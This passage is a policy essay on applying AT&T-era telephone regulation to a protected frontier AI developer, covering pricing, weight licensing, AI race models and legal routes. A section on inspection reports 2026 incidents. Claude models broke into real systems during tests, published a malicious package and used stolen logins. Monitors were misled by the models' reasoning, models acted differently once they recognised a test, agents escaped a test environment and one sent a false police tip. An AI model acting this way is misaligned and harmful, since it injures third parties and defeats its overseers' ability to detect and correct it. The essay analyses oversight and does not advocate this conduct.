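The phrase "similarly placed" offers a way to reconcile the duties. Suppose three companies want a model that is good at finding security flaws. One is a hospital's security contractor that has verified its identity and keeps records of its use. The second is an anonymous buyer that has done neither. The third has passed the same checks as the contractor but is about to be bought by the developer's main rival. The developer may refuse the anonymous buyer because it presents a different risk. But the developer must serve the other two on the same terms, because ownership by a rival doesn't make an attack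 more likely. The 1968 Carterfone ruling similarly let AT&T ban harmful devices but not harmless ones made by other companies.

Some refusals would still be hard to judge, because a rival with full access to a model could use its answers to train a competing one. The developer might call this a security risk, and would sometimes be right, for example if the copy lacked the original's safeguards. A regulator could ask whether the developer had applied the same limits to customers that don't compete with it, and an independent tester could check the claimed danger. The regulator would have to decide within days, since Windsurf had fewer than five days' notice.

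Ramzanali and Rajan say that their rule should allow exceptions for unlawful activity, the AI efforts of hostile countries, and misuse that creates fraud or security risks. Their sample law is less clear. It explicitly does not require a developer to serve companies that are under foreign adversaries' control or on government sanctions lists. But for malicious activity, it states only that nothing in the law requires a developer to "protect against" it. Read literally, this excuses a developer from guarding against criminals without stating that it may turn them away. A court would probably find such a refusal reasonable anyway, but the law should explicitly permit it so that companies don't have to risk a lawsuit.

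The draft also sets no minimum size, and its definition of a foundation model is so broad that it might cover a simple spam filter. Congress could fix both problems with a spending threshold like Ball and Ramakrishnan's.

Interoperability complements equal treatment, and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023) lists it among its tools for regulating AI. Lawrence suggests that standard connections between models and applications could do for AI what open connection did for telephone equipment. A start-up that could switch models without rewriting its software would be less vulnerable if a developer suddenly refused it access. Such standards would also be useful without a monopoly, and they don't require a regulator to judge anyone's motives.

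### Pricing computers that last four years

An equal-treatment rule doesn't stop a developer from charging all its customers too much. To prevent that, telephone regulators used rate-of-return regulation.

Take an invented developer that spends $30 billion a year on salaries, electricity and other operating costs. It also owns $100 billion of new compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them, which it writes off evenly over four years. The commission allows a 10 percent return. In the first year,

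Allowed revenue = $30 billion + $25 billion + (10% × $100 billion) = $65 billion

If the developer buys another $10 billion of compute, its depreciation goes up by $2.5 billion and its allowed profit by $1 billion, so it may collect $68.5 billion. Once the commission accepts the purchase, customers pay for it whether or not they needed it. This is the Averch–Johnson effect again. If investors would have accepted 8 percent, $200 million of the extra $1 billion is a pure gain for shareholders.

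The company would also have less reason to use its compute efficiently. If its researchers found a way to do the same work with $10 billion less compute, it would lose $1 billion a year in allowed profit at first, and the researchers' salaries would earn no return. Ball puts recent improvements in the efficiency of AI algorithms at around 400 percent a year. A pricing rule that made such improvements unprofitable could cost customers much more than the excess return.

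Still, the incentive to overbuy would be weaker than it was for telephone equipment, because the company earns a return only on capital it has not yet written off. At the rates in the example, $10 billion of compute would earn shareholders $0.5 billion above the cost of capital over its four-year life, compared with $2.1 billion for the same amount spent on switches that last twenty years.

The rule would also encourage developers that rent much of their compute to buy it, or to merge with a cloud company that already owns it. A data centre they own goes into the rate base, while rent paid to a cloud company is an operating cost and earns no return. Regulators would then face the Western Electric problem again, with one part of a corporate group selling expensive equipment to another part whose customers must cover the cost.

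The write-off period would matter more than the rate of return. If the commission let the developer write off its compute over two years instead of four, depreciation would be $50 billion and first-year revenue would rise from $65 billion to $90 billion. The 10 percent return is worth only $10 billion. Nobody knows how long a new chip will stay useful. If these chips stopped being competitive after three years, customers on the four-year schedule would still pay $27.5 billion for them in the fourth.

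Delay makes this worse. Suppose the commission expects customers to buy 65 billion tasks, sets a price of $1 each, and takes a year to finish the case. By then the compute has lost a quarter of its book value, and the developer may have bought more. The table shows the first year under the new price, assuming operating costs stay at $30 billion.

| During the rate case | Revenue the formula would allow | Revenue at $1 a task | Error |
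|---|---|---|---|
| No new compute, same demand | $62.5 billion | $65 billion | $2.5 billion too much |
| Another $100 billion of compute, same demand | $97.5 billion | $65 billion | $32.5 billion too little |
| Another $100 billion of compute, twice the demand | $97.5 billion | $130 billion | $32.5 billion too much |

Growth causes a huge error, which can go in either direction, while the ageing of the old compute causes a fairly small one. Knowledge Problem says that rate-of-return regulation works "tolerably well" when demand grows slowly and predictably, because forecasting errors are then modest. OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in the year to August 2026, so a commission would have to guess at future demand.

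A regulated price would also fall more slowly than a competitive one. According to American Affairs, competitive prices tend to settle near the cost of serving additional demand, while utility prices are meant to recover money the company has already spent. When a better chip appears, competing developers have to cut their prices even if they have not paid off their old chips, but a protected developer could keep charging customers for the old ones. Its customers would want to switch to cheaper suppliers, and the commission would have to keep those suppliers out for the developer to recover its costs.

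A commission could avoid some of this by setting a maximum price that fell automatically every three months. The developer would keep whatever it saved by using less compute, and nobody would have to calculate a rate base. But officials would have to guess how fast costs will fall. The developer would make monopoly profits if they guessed too low, and might cut its research or its safety staff to stay solvent if they guessed too high. Price control looks like the hardest of the telephone terms to adapt to AI.

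### Patents, secrets and model weights

The 1956 decree permitted competitors to use inventions they could already read about in public patents. Licensees could also buy Western Electric's drawings and specifications.

An AI developer's most valuable knowledge is mostly secret. It includes the training data, the code, the methods that worked, the many that failed, and the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A decree limited to patents would therefore give others access to very little of it. To have an effect like the 1956 decree's, a government would have to order the company to disclose secrets.

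If a court decides that a patent licence was a mistake, it can order the licensee to stop using the patent, but it cannot recover every copy of a model's weights once they have spread. Ball notes that people who have the weights can remove the model's safeguards, frequently with very little computing power. A regulator that misjudged a dangerous model and required its developer to license the weights could not undo the mistake.

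The developer could license its weights only to approved companies, much as the 1956 decree kept AT&T's technical information from foreign-controlled companies. But someone could steal the weights from any licensee, so each new one would add to the risk. If each company had a 2 percent chance of a theft in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft among ten companies would be about 18 percent.

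Training methods pose a similar problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a hostile country could steal a powerful algorithmic secret and use it to build strong models. They add that a law trying to describe such secrets in advance might reveal them. A list of methods that a developer had to license, or was forbidden to license, could also reveal them.

The case for sharing safety methods is much better. Ball lists several areas where developers could avoid duplicating research, including finding sabotage in training data, keeping models under control, resisting attempts to get around safeguards and detecting illicit requests. AT&T's 1952 transistor symposium could be a model. The leading developer would show other companies how it tests and protects its most capable system, without explaining how to build it. Since direct exchanges between competitors could break antitrust law, Ball would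 have a government agency or a private certifier pass the information on.

OpenAI's charter goes further, committing the company to "stop competing with and start assisting this project" if a safety-conscious project gets close to artificial general intelligence first. That help could include everything OpenAI knows about making models more capable. Such an arrangement might end a dangerous race, but it would also combine two of the leading developers, so it would need the kind of antitrust permission a merger needs.

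The line between safety and capability isn't always clear. A method that makes a model follow its instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more powerful. Techniques for defeating a model's safeguards would help other developers repair theirs, but would also help criminals. A workable licence might require the developer to share its safety tests, incident findings and defences with other developers in confidence, but not its weights or training recipes. Under such a licence, an independent body would decide the mixed cases. This would do less for competition than the 1956 patents did, because a newcomer would learn how to protect a frontier model but not how to train one.

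### Should a model maker sell applications?

The government kept AT&T out of computing in 1956 and kept the regional companies out of manufacturing and most long-distance service in 1984. An equivalent rule for AI would let a developer sell access to its model but bar it from selling coding agents, legal assistants and medical tools built on that model.

Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, would let AI developers build applications but ban them from using their control of the model to hold back competing ones. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act already forbids large platforms from favouring their own products, but the European Commission recently decided not to extend the Act's coverage to generative AI services.

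A Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper on what Congress might do after an AI crash includes a stronger remedy, a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. The Accelerator's 2023 brief also lists structural separation, which means keeping a company out of markets where it would compete with its own customers.

A ban on unfair conduct is harder to enforce than it sounds. Suppose a developer charges outside applications $10 for AI work that costs it $6 to supply. Its own application uses the same work, has $3 of other costs, and sells for $12, so the company makes $3 on each sale. An equally efficient start-up pays $10 for the AI work and $3 for everything else, so it loses $1 on each sale if it matches that price. Making the developer charge its own application $10 wouldn't help the start-up, because the money would stay within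 the company. The regulator would have to require a retail price of at least $13, which means supervising the prices of applications as well as models and forcing customers to pay more.

Separation would remove the developer's motive to do this. William Baxter broke up the Bell System for the same reason, after the FCC had spent decades trying to police the company's conduct. But a complete ban needs a boundary between models and applications, which are already hard to tell apart. A chatbot may be little more than a model with a text box. A coding agent is a model that can run programs and correct its own mistakes, and its developer may have trained the model for that work. If outside companies had to build all the agents, the developer would learn less about where its models fail and might improve them more slowly.

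The boundary would also move, as AT&T's did once telephone switches became computers, and AI products change much faster than telephone equipment did. A rule written for chatbots in 2023 would barely have covered agents that work on their own for a day.

How strictly to regulate a developer that also sells applications depends on how much protection it receives. While several developers compete, a ban on discrimination, with quick rulings on complaints, seems enough, because an application company that is treated unfairly can usually switch to another model. If one developer had an exclusive licence, its applications should at least be in a separate company with different owners, which would buy access to the model on the same published terms as everyone else. A subsidiary under the same owners would still give the licence holder a reason to undercut the start-ups that depend on it.

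## Would protection from competition make an AI developer safer?

AT&T's defenders said that a monopoly could look after the network better than competing companies could. This argument is stronger for AI in one respect. A telephone company that rushed out a bad switch spoiled its own customers' calls, while many AI researchers fear accidents that would harm people who never used the product.

Former employees of AI companies have described the pressure to hurry. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), resigned in May 2024 and complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". Another safety researcher who left OpenAI said that even if one company wants to be responsible, "others can still cut corners to catch up". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*,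 quotes both to argue that AI companies should be free to cooperate on safety, but their complaint could also support protecting one company from competition.

A developer protected from competition could test a model for a year before releasing it without losing customers to a rival. It could also fund a line of safety research for a decade, as the Bell System funded physics. Regulators could send all their inspectors to one company and get to know it well.

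### Why more teams could mean less caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the racing argument into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

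A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If *n* teams all choose the same safety, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But its own carelessness matters only if it wins, so the cut costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

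*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If the result is above 1, the teams choose total safety. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5 and face a 50 percent chance of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2 and face an 80 percent chance. A single team has no competitors, so it takes every precaution and the risk is zero.

That zero depends on the assumption that the only drawback of precautions is falling behind in the race. In practice, even a monopoly's precautions use staff and computers that could otherwise earn it money. In the formula, reducing the enmity between two teams from 1 to 0.5 would also lead both to choose total safety, without either leaving the market. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust and sharing discoveries as well as merging teams.

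More teams can reduce the danger. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. When *e* is 0.5 and *μ* is 5, meaning skill matters much more than risk-taking, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. When *μ* is 1, it rises from 56 percent to 72 percent.

In most later models, too, crowded races are more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, a larger share of their combined resources goes to speed. Above a certain number, companies keep racing even when they expect success to leave them worse off, because a rival's disaster would ruin them anyway. Dziuda told her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026),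 that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. This is close to the AT&T bargain, but with a few companies instead of one.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attaches numbers to a similar argument. Three companies race through an 18-month period in which AI takes over AI research, with an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard (the monthly risks added together) by at least

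*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of companies and *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent. *π* is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, and *κ* measures how much arriving early improves a company's odds of winning. For three companies the threshold is about 8.3 percent a month. For two it is 5.0 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 53 percent. For one company the threshold equals the discount rate. Gan gets the same low threshold when one rule sets every company's speed, and the chance of catastrophe is then 6 percent.

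These figures describe a hypothetical scenario. Gan takes the 75 percent from another group's worked example and chooses *κ* so that the companies race at an assumed speed. Still, the calculation shows why removing one of three rivals might achieve much less than removing two.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the best reason to doubt that only a monopoly would slow down. In its model, two companies watch each other, and disaster becomes possible once the leading AI gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high enough, the leader waits for safety research to catch up, because a disaster would end its profits too. At intermediate levels, the companies might do either. Restraint is harder when they can hide new models for a while, because a company that resumes racing can build a lead before its rival notices. Openness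 about unreleased models could therefore bring some of the benefit of a monopoly.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers modest support for the racing argument, based on the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step. An unsafe move advanced the player one and a half steps and paid more, but raised the chance of a personal setback. Players chose unsafe moves more often after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The support is only modest because the researchers found this pattern after their planned hypotheses had failed, and because the players were risking their own winnings rather than other people's lives. The result also suggests that protecting a leader might make the leader more cautious without having the same effect on those trying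 to catch up.

### What would the company do with its slack?

A company with no rivals may have more money to spend on safety, but it can also spend that money on other things. The companies in Gan's model earn nothing from serving customers, so they would move their customers' computing power into safety research if they could choose how to use it. A real monopoly could sell that computing power, pay larger dividends or let its costs rise.

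Bell Labs shows that a monopoly's protected revenue can pay for long-term research, but AT&T's managers chose to spend it that way, and most foreign telephone monopolies did not. If regulators set an AI developer's prices by the formula they used for AT&T, the developer would earn a return on the computers it bought but not on its safety researchers' salaries.

Even a rational monopoly would take risks that the public might reject. The 6 percent chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario is the best level for the companies, because the calculation counts only their own losses. Someone would have to make the protected company account for everyone else's losses too.

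Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, expects protection to produce neglect. His example is Western Union, which bought up its telegraph rivals and then put profit ahead of its network. In 1883 one critic wrote that "as a telegraph for the people it is a signal failure". Sending ten words cost 38 cents in the United States, while sending twenty cost 25 cents in England. But the British Post Office had owned England's telegraphs since 1870, so the price comparison is between a private near-monopoly and a state monopoly, which makes it weak evidence about the effects of competition.

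Frazier's better argument is that a large business choosing between two equally capable AI models will probably buy the safer one, and a monopoly would remove that choice. Pressure from customers works well against faults that hurt the buyer, such as an agent that deletes files, but badly against accidents that would hurt everyone, because each buyer gains so little by paying to prevent them. Frazier also accepts that having many companies at the frontier may make the worst outcomes more likely.

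The better argument for protection is that a safety duty may achieve more when companies aren't racing. In Gan's model, when the three racing companies have to spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, they also race faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety spending and a common limit on speed, the chance of catastrophe is 4 percent.

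### Rivals that the licence doesn't cover

An exclusive American licence would stop other American companies from competing, but not Chinese ones. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 60 percent chance of disaster. If four of them are American and merge, leaving two teams from rival countries with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls only to 50 percent.

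A protected developer that slowed down alone would have a similar problem. When one of Gan's three companies almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. Risk falls only about a quarter as much as it would if all three almost stopped.

A company could also delay only briefly without falling behind. In Gan's scenario, a shared delay of twelve months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. But the best open-weight model was about three months behind in December 2026. If its developer kept up the same pace, an American company that paused for a year would fall behind after about three months and stay behind for the other nine.

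Protection might also make foreign governments more anxious. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too, and they could easily mistake a state-backed monopoly for a national race project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that such a race would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. But a government might find it easier to hold one company to an international agreement than to hold six.

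Open development doesn't have to make the race worse. Gan finds that if every company published its discoveries at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, companies publish late and keep much of their work private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published. But the result suggests that secrecy helps drive the race, and a protected company would probably want to keep its work secret.

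### What could an inspector see?

A telephone commission could count dropped calls, measure how long customers waited for repairs, and send an engineer to check that a switch existed. Customers also noticed most faults themselves. Dangerous behaviour by an AI model can be much rarer and harder to see than a telephone fault.

If a model does something seriously harmful once in every 100,000 tasks, a regulator that tests it on 10,000 tasks has a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give the model 50 million tasks a day, it will do serious harm about 500 times a day. This assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use, which the incidents of 2026 give reason to doubt.

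In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on the public site from which most people install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

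Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three incidents, but it missed a set of tests that had also had internet access. It found the fourth incident, from January, while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it accepted the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had too readily ignored evidence that the targets were real. One of its newer automated monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would still have missed the Mythos 5 case because it took the reasoning as evidence that no real harm was happening. A government inspector with the same records could easily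 have made the same mistake.

A less dangerous case also came to light slowly. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Telephone customers notice when a line fails and complain, but the police had no way to know that an AI model had written to them.

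Retests of newer models gave encouraging results, but they are hard to interpret because the models may have become safer, better at recognising tests, or both. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30 percent of the time. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. In October, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported a similar result for an incident from its own tests. Newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said that they were in a test.

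Testers can reduce this problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test records so realistic that none of the models in the study could reliably tell them from records of real use. The study still lists models' awareness of tests and the range of situations it covers among its limitations.

None of this makes safety duties useless, but some are much easier to check than others:

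| Duty | What an inspector could examine | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep test systems off the internet | Network settings and traffic | Little, if inspectors check often |
| Keep full records of what models do | A sample of the records | Nobody notices a harmful act among millions of records |
| Spend a set sum on safety research | The accounts | The research doesn't work |
| Report incidents within days | Reports and records side by side | Nobody has found the incident yet |
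| Release only models that avoid serious harm | Test results | The model behaves differently in real use |

The incidents don't show that competition caused the failures. All four of Anthropic's cases came from tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented them. A protected company could make the same mistake, and fewer outsiders might be looking for it if there were only one developer.

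### Losing the comparison

Having several developers helped people understand the incidents. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped from a test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) cited that disclosure, described Anthropic's own cases and encouraged other companies to search their records.

Government testers could also compare models. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems on July 28 and found that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A fair comparison would need the number of runs each model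 had. But such a large gap gives a regulator a reason to ask Anthropic what it did differently, and makes it harder for any company to claim that such behaviour is unavoidable.

If only one American developer were left, a regulator could still compare each model with the last, as Anthropic did, or test foreign models. But it could no longer compare two American companies' methods at the same time. Telephone commissions had a similar problem when they tried to judge Western Electric's prices.

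### Do security duties need a monopoly?

Lawrence thinks the telephone's history shows that companies can carry out public duties without protection from competition. His main example is wiretapping, a duty that competing American mobile operators all carry out. The operators have set up service centres for the police and standard ways to deliver data, while separate laws set out what officials may request and when a judge must approve it. Some internet companies also voluntarily screen messages for child sexual abuse material.

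This is good evidence against the claim that a regulator can manage only one company. Inspectors can learn to deal with several companies, and common reporting standards make the work easier. Lawrence acknowledges that most telephone companies operate within one country, while AI companies operate worldwide.

His comparison is less useful for understanding racing. A mobile operator doesn't fall behind its rivals by answering wiretap requests, since they all have to answer them. The police also know whether they received the records they asked for, while nobody can be sure that an AI model has no dangerous behaviors left. And if one operator handles a request badly, the police may lose a case, but one careless AI developer could do much more harm. *To regulate or not* (2019), another mathematical study of AI races, finds that regulation becomes necessary in more situations as the number of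 teams grows, because it is more likely that at least one of them will ignore safety and win.

Companies can also cooperate without merging. Felstead's options include joint testing and sharing accident reports, and he notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Such cooperation could lower what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity while keeping a second company for comparison.

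### Safety as a reason to exclude rivals

AT&T justified its ban on other companies' telephones by citing a danger to the network that was partly real. The FCC could eventually replace the ban with a fairer rule because engineers knew how to measure a harmful voltage. Engineers have no comparable way to measure whether a frontier AI model will behave well. If a protected developer claimed that a newcomer's model was unsafe, a regulator would find it hard to tell whether the developer was sincere or trying to keep out a competitor.

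Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established companies' profits. Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by UChicago Harris, replies that companies may sincerely want common rules because these relieve the pressure to cut corners. The same company can want both protected profits and common safety rules. A useful test is whether it would accept the safety duties without the exclusive licence.

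Even an honest regulator might exclude a safer design. Frazier warns that officials tend to judge new risks more harshly than familiar ones, which favours whatever is already on the market. If one company's methods became the official standard, a newcomer with a better approach would have to convince officials who had only inspected that company's methods. An exclusive licence would also prevent the newcomer from building a frontier model to show that its approach works.

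### One company with the state behind it

The other danger is the power a single developer would hold. AT&T could delay a competitor's connection, but it couldn't do most of its customers' work for them. If AI came to do much of a country's office work, research and military planning, its only supplier would have enormous influence over everyone else. A government that controlled the supplier could also use AI against its opponents, and no other company would be able to refuse.

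The supplier would also be hard to punish. Frazier notes that governments have to regulate concentrated industries gently to avoid driving companies out of business. The Defense Department used a related argument in the 1950s to help AT&T keep Western Electric. If a regulator found a serious breach by the country's only frontier developer, it could hardly shut the company down while hospitals and the army depended on its models.

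Defenders of protection can reply that the race may produce a monopoly anyway. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first team to succeed will have an extremely powerful machine. If so, the real choice might be between a monopoly with public duties and one without any. This is a serious argument if one company is about to win permanently. But in late 2026 the market leader keeps changing, so a licence would be more likely to create a concentration of power than to control one.

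### When would protection help?

Protection would help most if the danger came mainly from a few domestic companies racing each other, and if their lead over the nearest foreign or open-weight developer was longer than the safety work would take. A three-month lead would leave time for several extra weeks of testing, but not for a long pause.

The company would also have to let inspectors examine much more than test scores. Anthropic agreed to let METR examine records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. That agreement was voluntary and ran for eight weeks at first. A protected developer should be required to give such access permanently, to inspectors it doesn't choose or pay.

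Regulators would need at least one other capable developer to compare with the protected company and to replace it if they cancelled its licence. This could be a public laboratory. UChicago Harris reports that, in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a government project that puts safety before speed could also make private companies more cautious. Regulators could instead protect two or three companies, but these might still race one another, as the 53 percent risk with two companies in Gan's scenario suggests.

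Finally, the company must be able to lose its protection. If its licence lapsed every two years unless independent testers supported renewal, managers would have a reason to spend their slack on safety. With a permanent licence, the public would have to rely on the managers' good intentions.

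## Could the US government and an AI developer strike and enforce such a bargain today?

A revocable licence with permanent inspections would need a legal form, and each side would need a way to make the other keep its promises. In 1913, AT&T faced an antitrust suit and a Postmaster General who wanted to take over its network. The US government now has faster ways to hurt an AI developer than it had to hurt AT&T, but its antitrust case would be weaker.

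### What each side could offer or threaten

To win a suit against a company for monopolising a market, the Justice Department has to show that the company has a monopoly or is close to getting one. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a senior White House economic official, said that in AI "concentration does not seem to be a problem here right now". According to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), he counted at least five frontier labs, whose models keep overtaking one another. The department would have trouble persuading a judge that any of them meets that test.

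The government can act much faster by other means. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline that day and said the order gave no specific security concern, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The administration also asked OpenAI that month to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on Anthropic at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

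Developers can offer early testing, slower releases and access for government agencies. They can also refuse to sell on the government's terms, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. But AT&T could make commitments covering about half the country's telephones and nearly all its long-distance lines, while an AI developer can make them only for its own models.

Nationalisation is the harshest threat, as it was in 1913. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that states have repeatedly taken control of technologies that could challenge their authority, from tanks to supercomputers, and that frontier AI is now meeting the same response. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders have suggested nationalising AI developers that the markets reject. This would have some appeal after a crash, because the public would own the developers it rescued and the big cloud companies would not absorb them.

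A government that took over an AI developer would get less lasting property than Burleson did in 1918, because telephone wires last for decades, while chips soon lose their value and researchers can resign. The government would also own the company it was supposed to inspect. Public ownership or control doesn't necessarily mean stricter terms for the company, either. In 1918 the government left Vail in charge of the telephones and guaranteed AT&T's dividends.

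### Four legal routes

The 1956 settlement was a consent decree, which a court can issue only to settle a lawsuit. The procedure has been stricter since 1974, when Congress passed the Tunney Act after a scandal over the Nixon administration's settlement with the conglomerate ITT. The act requires the Justice Department to publish a proposed antitrust decree at least sixty days before it takes effect, explain how it would affect competition, and answer public comments. The company must disclose its contacts with federal officials about the settlement, except those between its lawyers in the case and the Justice Department. A judge must then find that the decree is in the public interest, and may call witnesses before deciding.

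If the Tunney Act had applied in 1956, AT&T would probably have had to disclose that it drafted the letter the Defense Secretary sent on its behalf. Judge Greene used the act in 1982 to obtain changes to the settlement that broke up the Bell System. But the act is more likely to expose a bad deal than to stop it, because judges usually defer to the Justice Department's choice of remedy.

A more basic limit is that a decree binds only the defendant. It could make a developer license its patents or accept inspectors, but it couldn't stop other companies from training models. AT&T's decree didn't need to keep competitors out, because state and federal law already excluded most of them. An AI decree would therefore impose duties like AT&T's without giving the developer AT&T's protection from competition.

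Gail Slater, then head of the antitrust division, seemed to want that in September 2025. In a speech summarised by the law firm Mintz (2025), she cited the 1956 decree as a remedy that helped start Silicon Valley. She also warned against tolerating domestic monopoly power, even when its defenders cite national security.

The full bargain would require a statute, because only Congress can forbid others to compete or stop private parties from suing. Members of Congress have proposed legislation on parts of the subject. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with requirements for the largest frontier developers. In July, members of both chambers introduced bills providing for testing before release and a way to shut down the most powerful systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech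 Policy Roundup* (2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill in September.

A licence would normally require such a statute. President Trump's executive order of early June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, and ruled out mandatory licensing. Bloomberg reported in July that the administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models. Unless Congress gave that regulator authority over all developers, a company could ignore it, and a licence would not protect its holder from unlicensed competitors.

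The government could sign a long purchase contract, with safety duties in its terms, much sooner. But federal contracts usually let the government cancel for its own convenience, paying for the work done but not for the profits the company expected. A developer that relied on such a contract to build data centres would take a large risk.

| Route | What the developer could get | What it could owe | How the deal could end |
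|---|---|---|---|
| Consent decree | The end of a lawsuit | Duties connected to the alleged violation | The decree expires, or a court changes it |
| Statute | Exclusive rights, an antitrust exemption or a liability shield | Any lawful duty, on any number of companies | Congress repeals or amends it |
| Licence | Permission to train or release models | Tests, reports and inspections | The regulator withdraws or does not renew it |
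| Contract | Guaranteed revenue | Whatever the contract specifies | The government cancels it |

### The exemption that developers wanted

The closest thing to such a bargain in 2026 was a request for permission to slow down together. In June, the Anthropic Institute published an essay on AI that could design and build its own successor without human help. The essay ended by calling for a slowdown, and Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent such a pause. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products looks much like such a restraint.

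Members of Congress had already drafted a way round this. Robert Latta, a Republican congressman from Ohio, proposed it as an amendment to a House bill (Latta 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). On July 13 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks filed a similar amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record 2026, pages beginning with *Senate Resolution 801*). Both amendments borrow definitions from a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. A proposal in Lawfare had suggested that law's antitrust exemption as a model.

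The amendments would let two or more companies share information about serious AI security risks or help each other address them. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI, if they first told the Attorney General in writing which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction went. The risks include AI that helps with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, people losing control of an AI system, and AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these.

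The protection is fairly weak. A company could not use it to block a lawsuit in advance. It would have to prove in court that it acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial" part of the cooperation had another purpose. Suppose four developers postpone their next models for three months, and one of them saves $1 billion because it can keep selling its old model. The developer would say the saving was a side effect, but a jury might think it was part of the purpose, and the company would then lose its defence.

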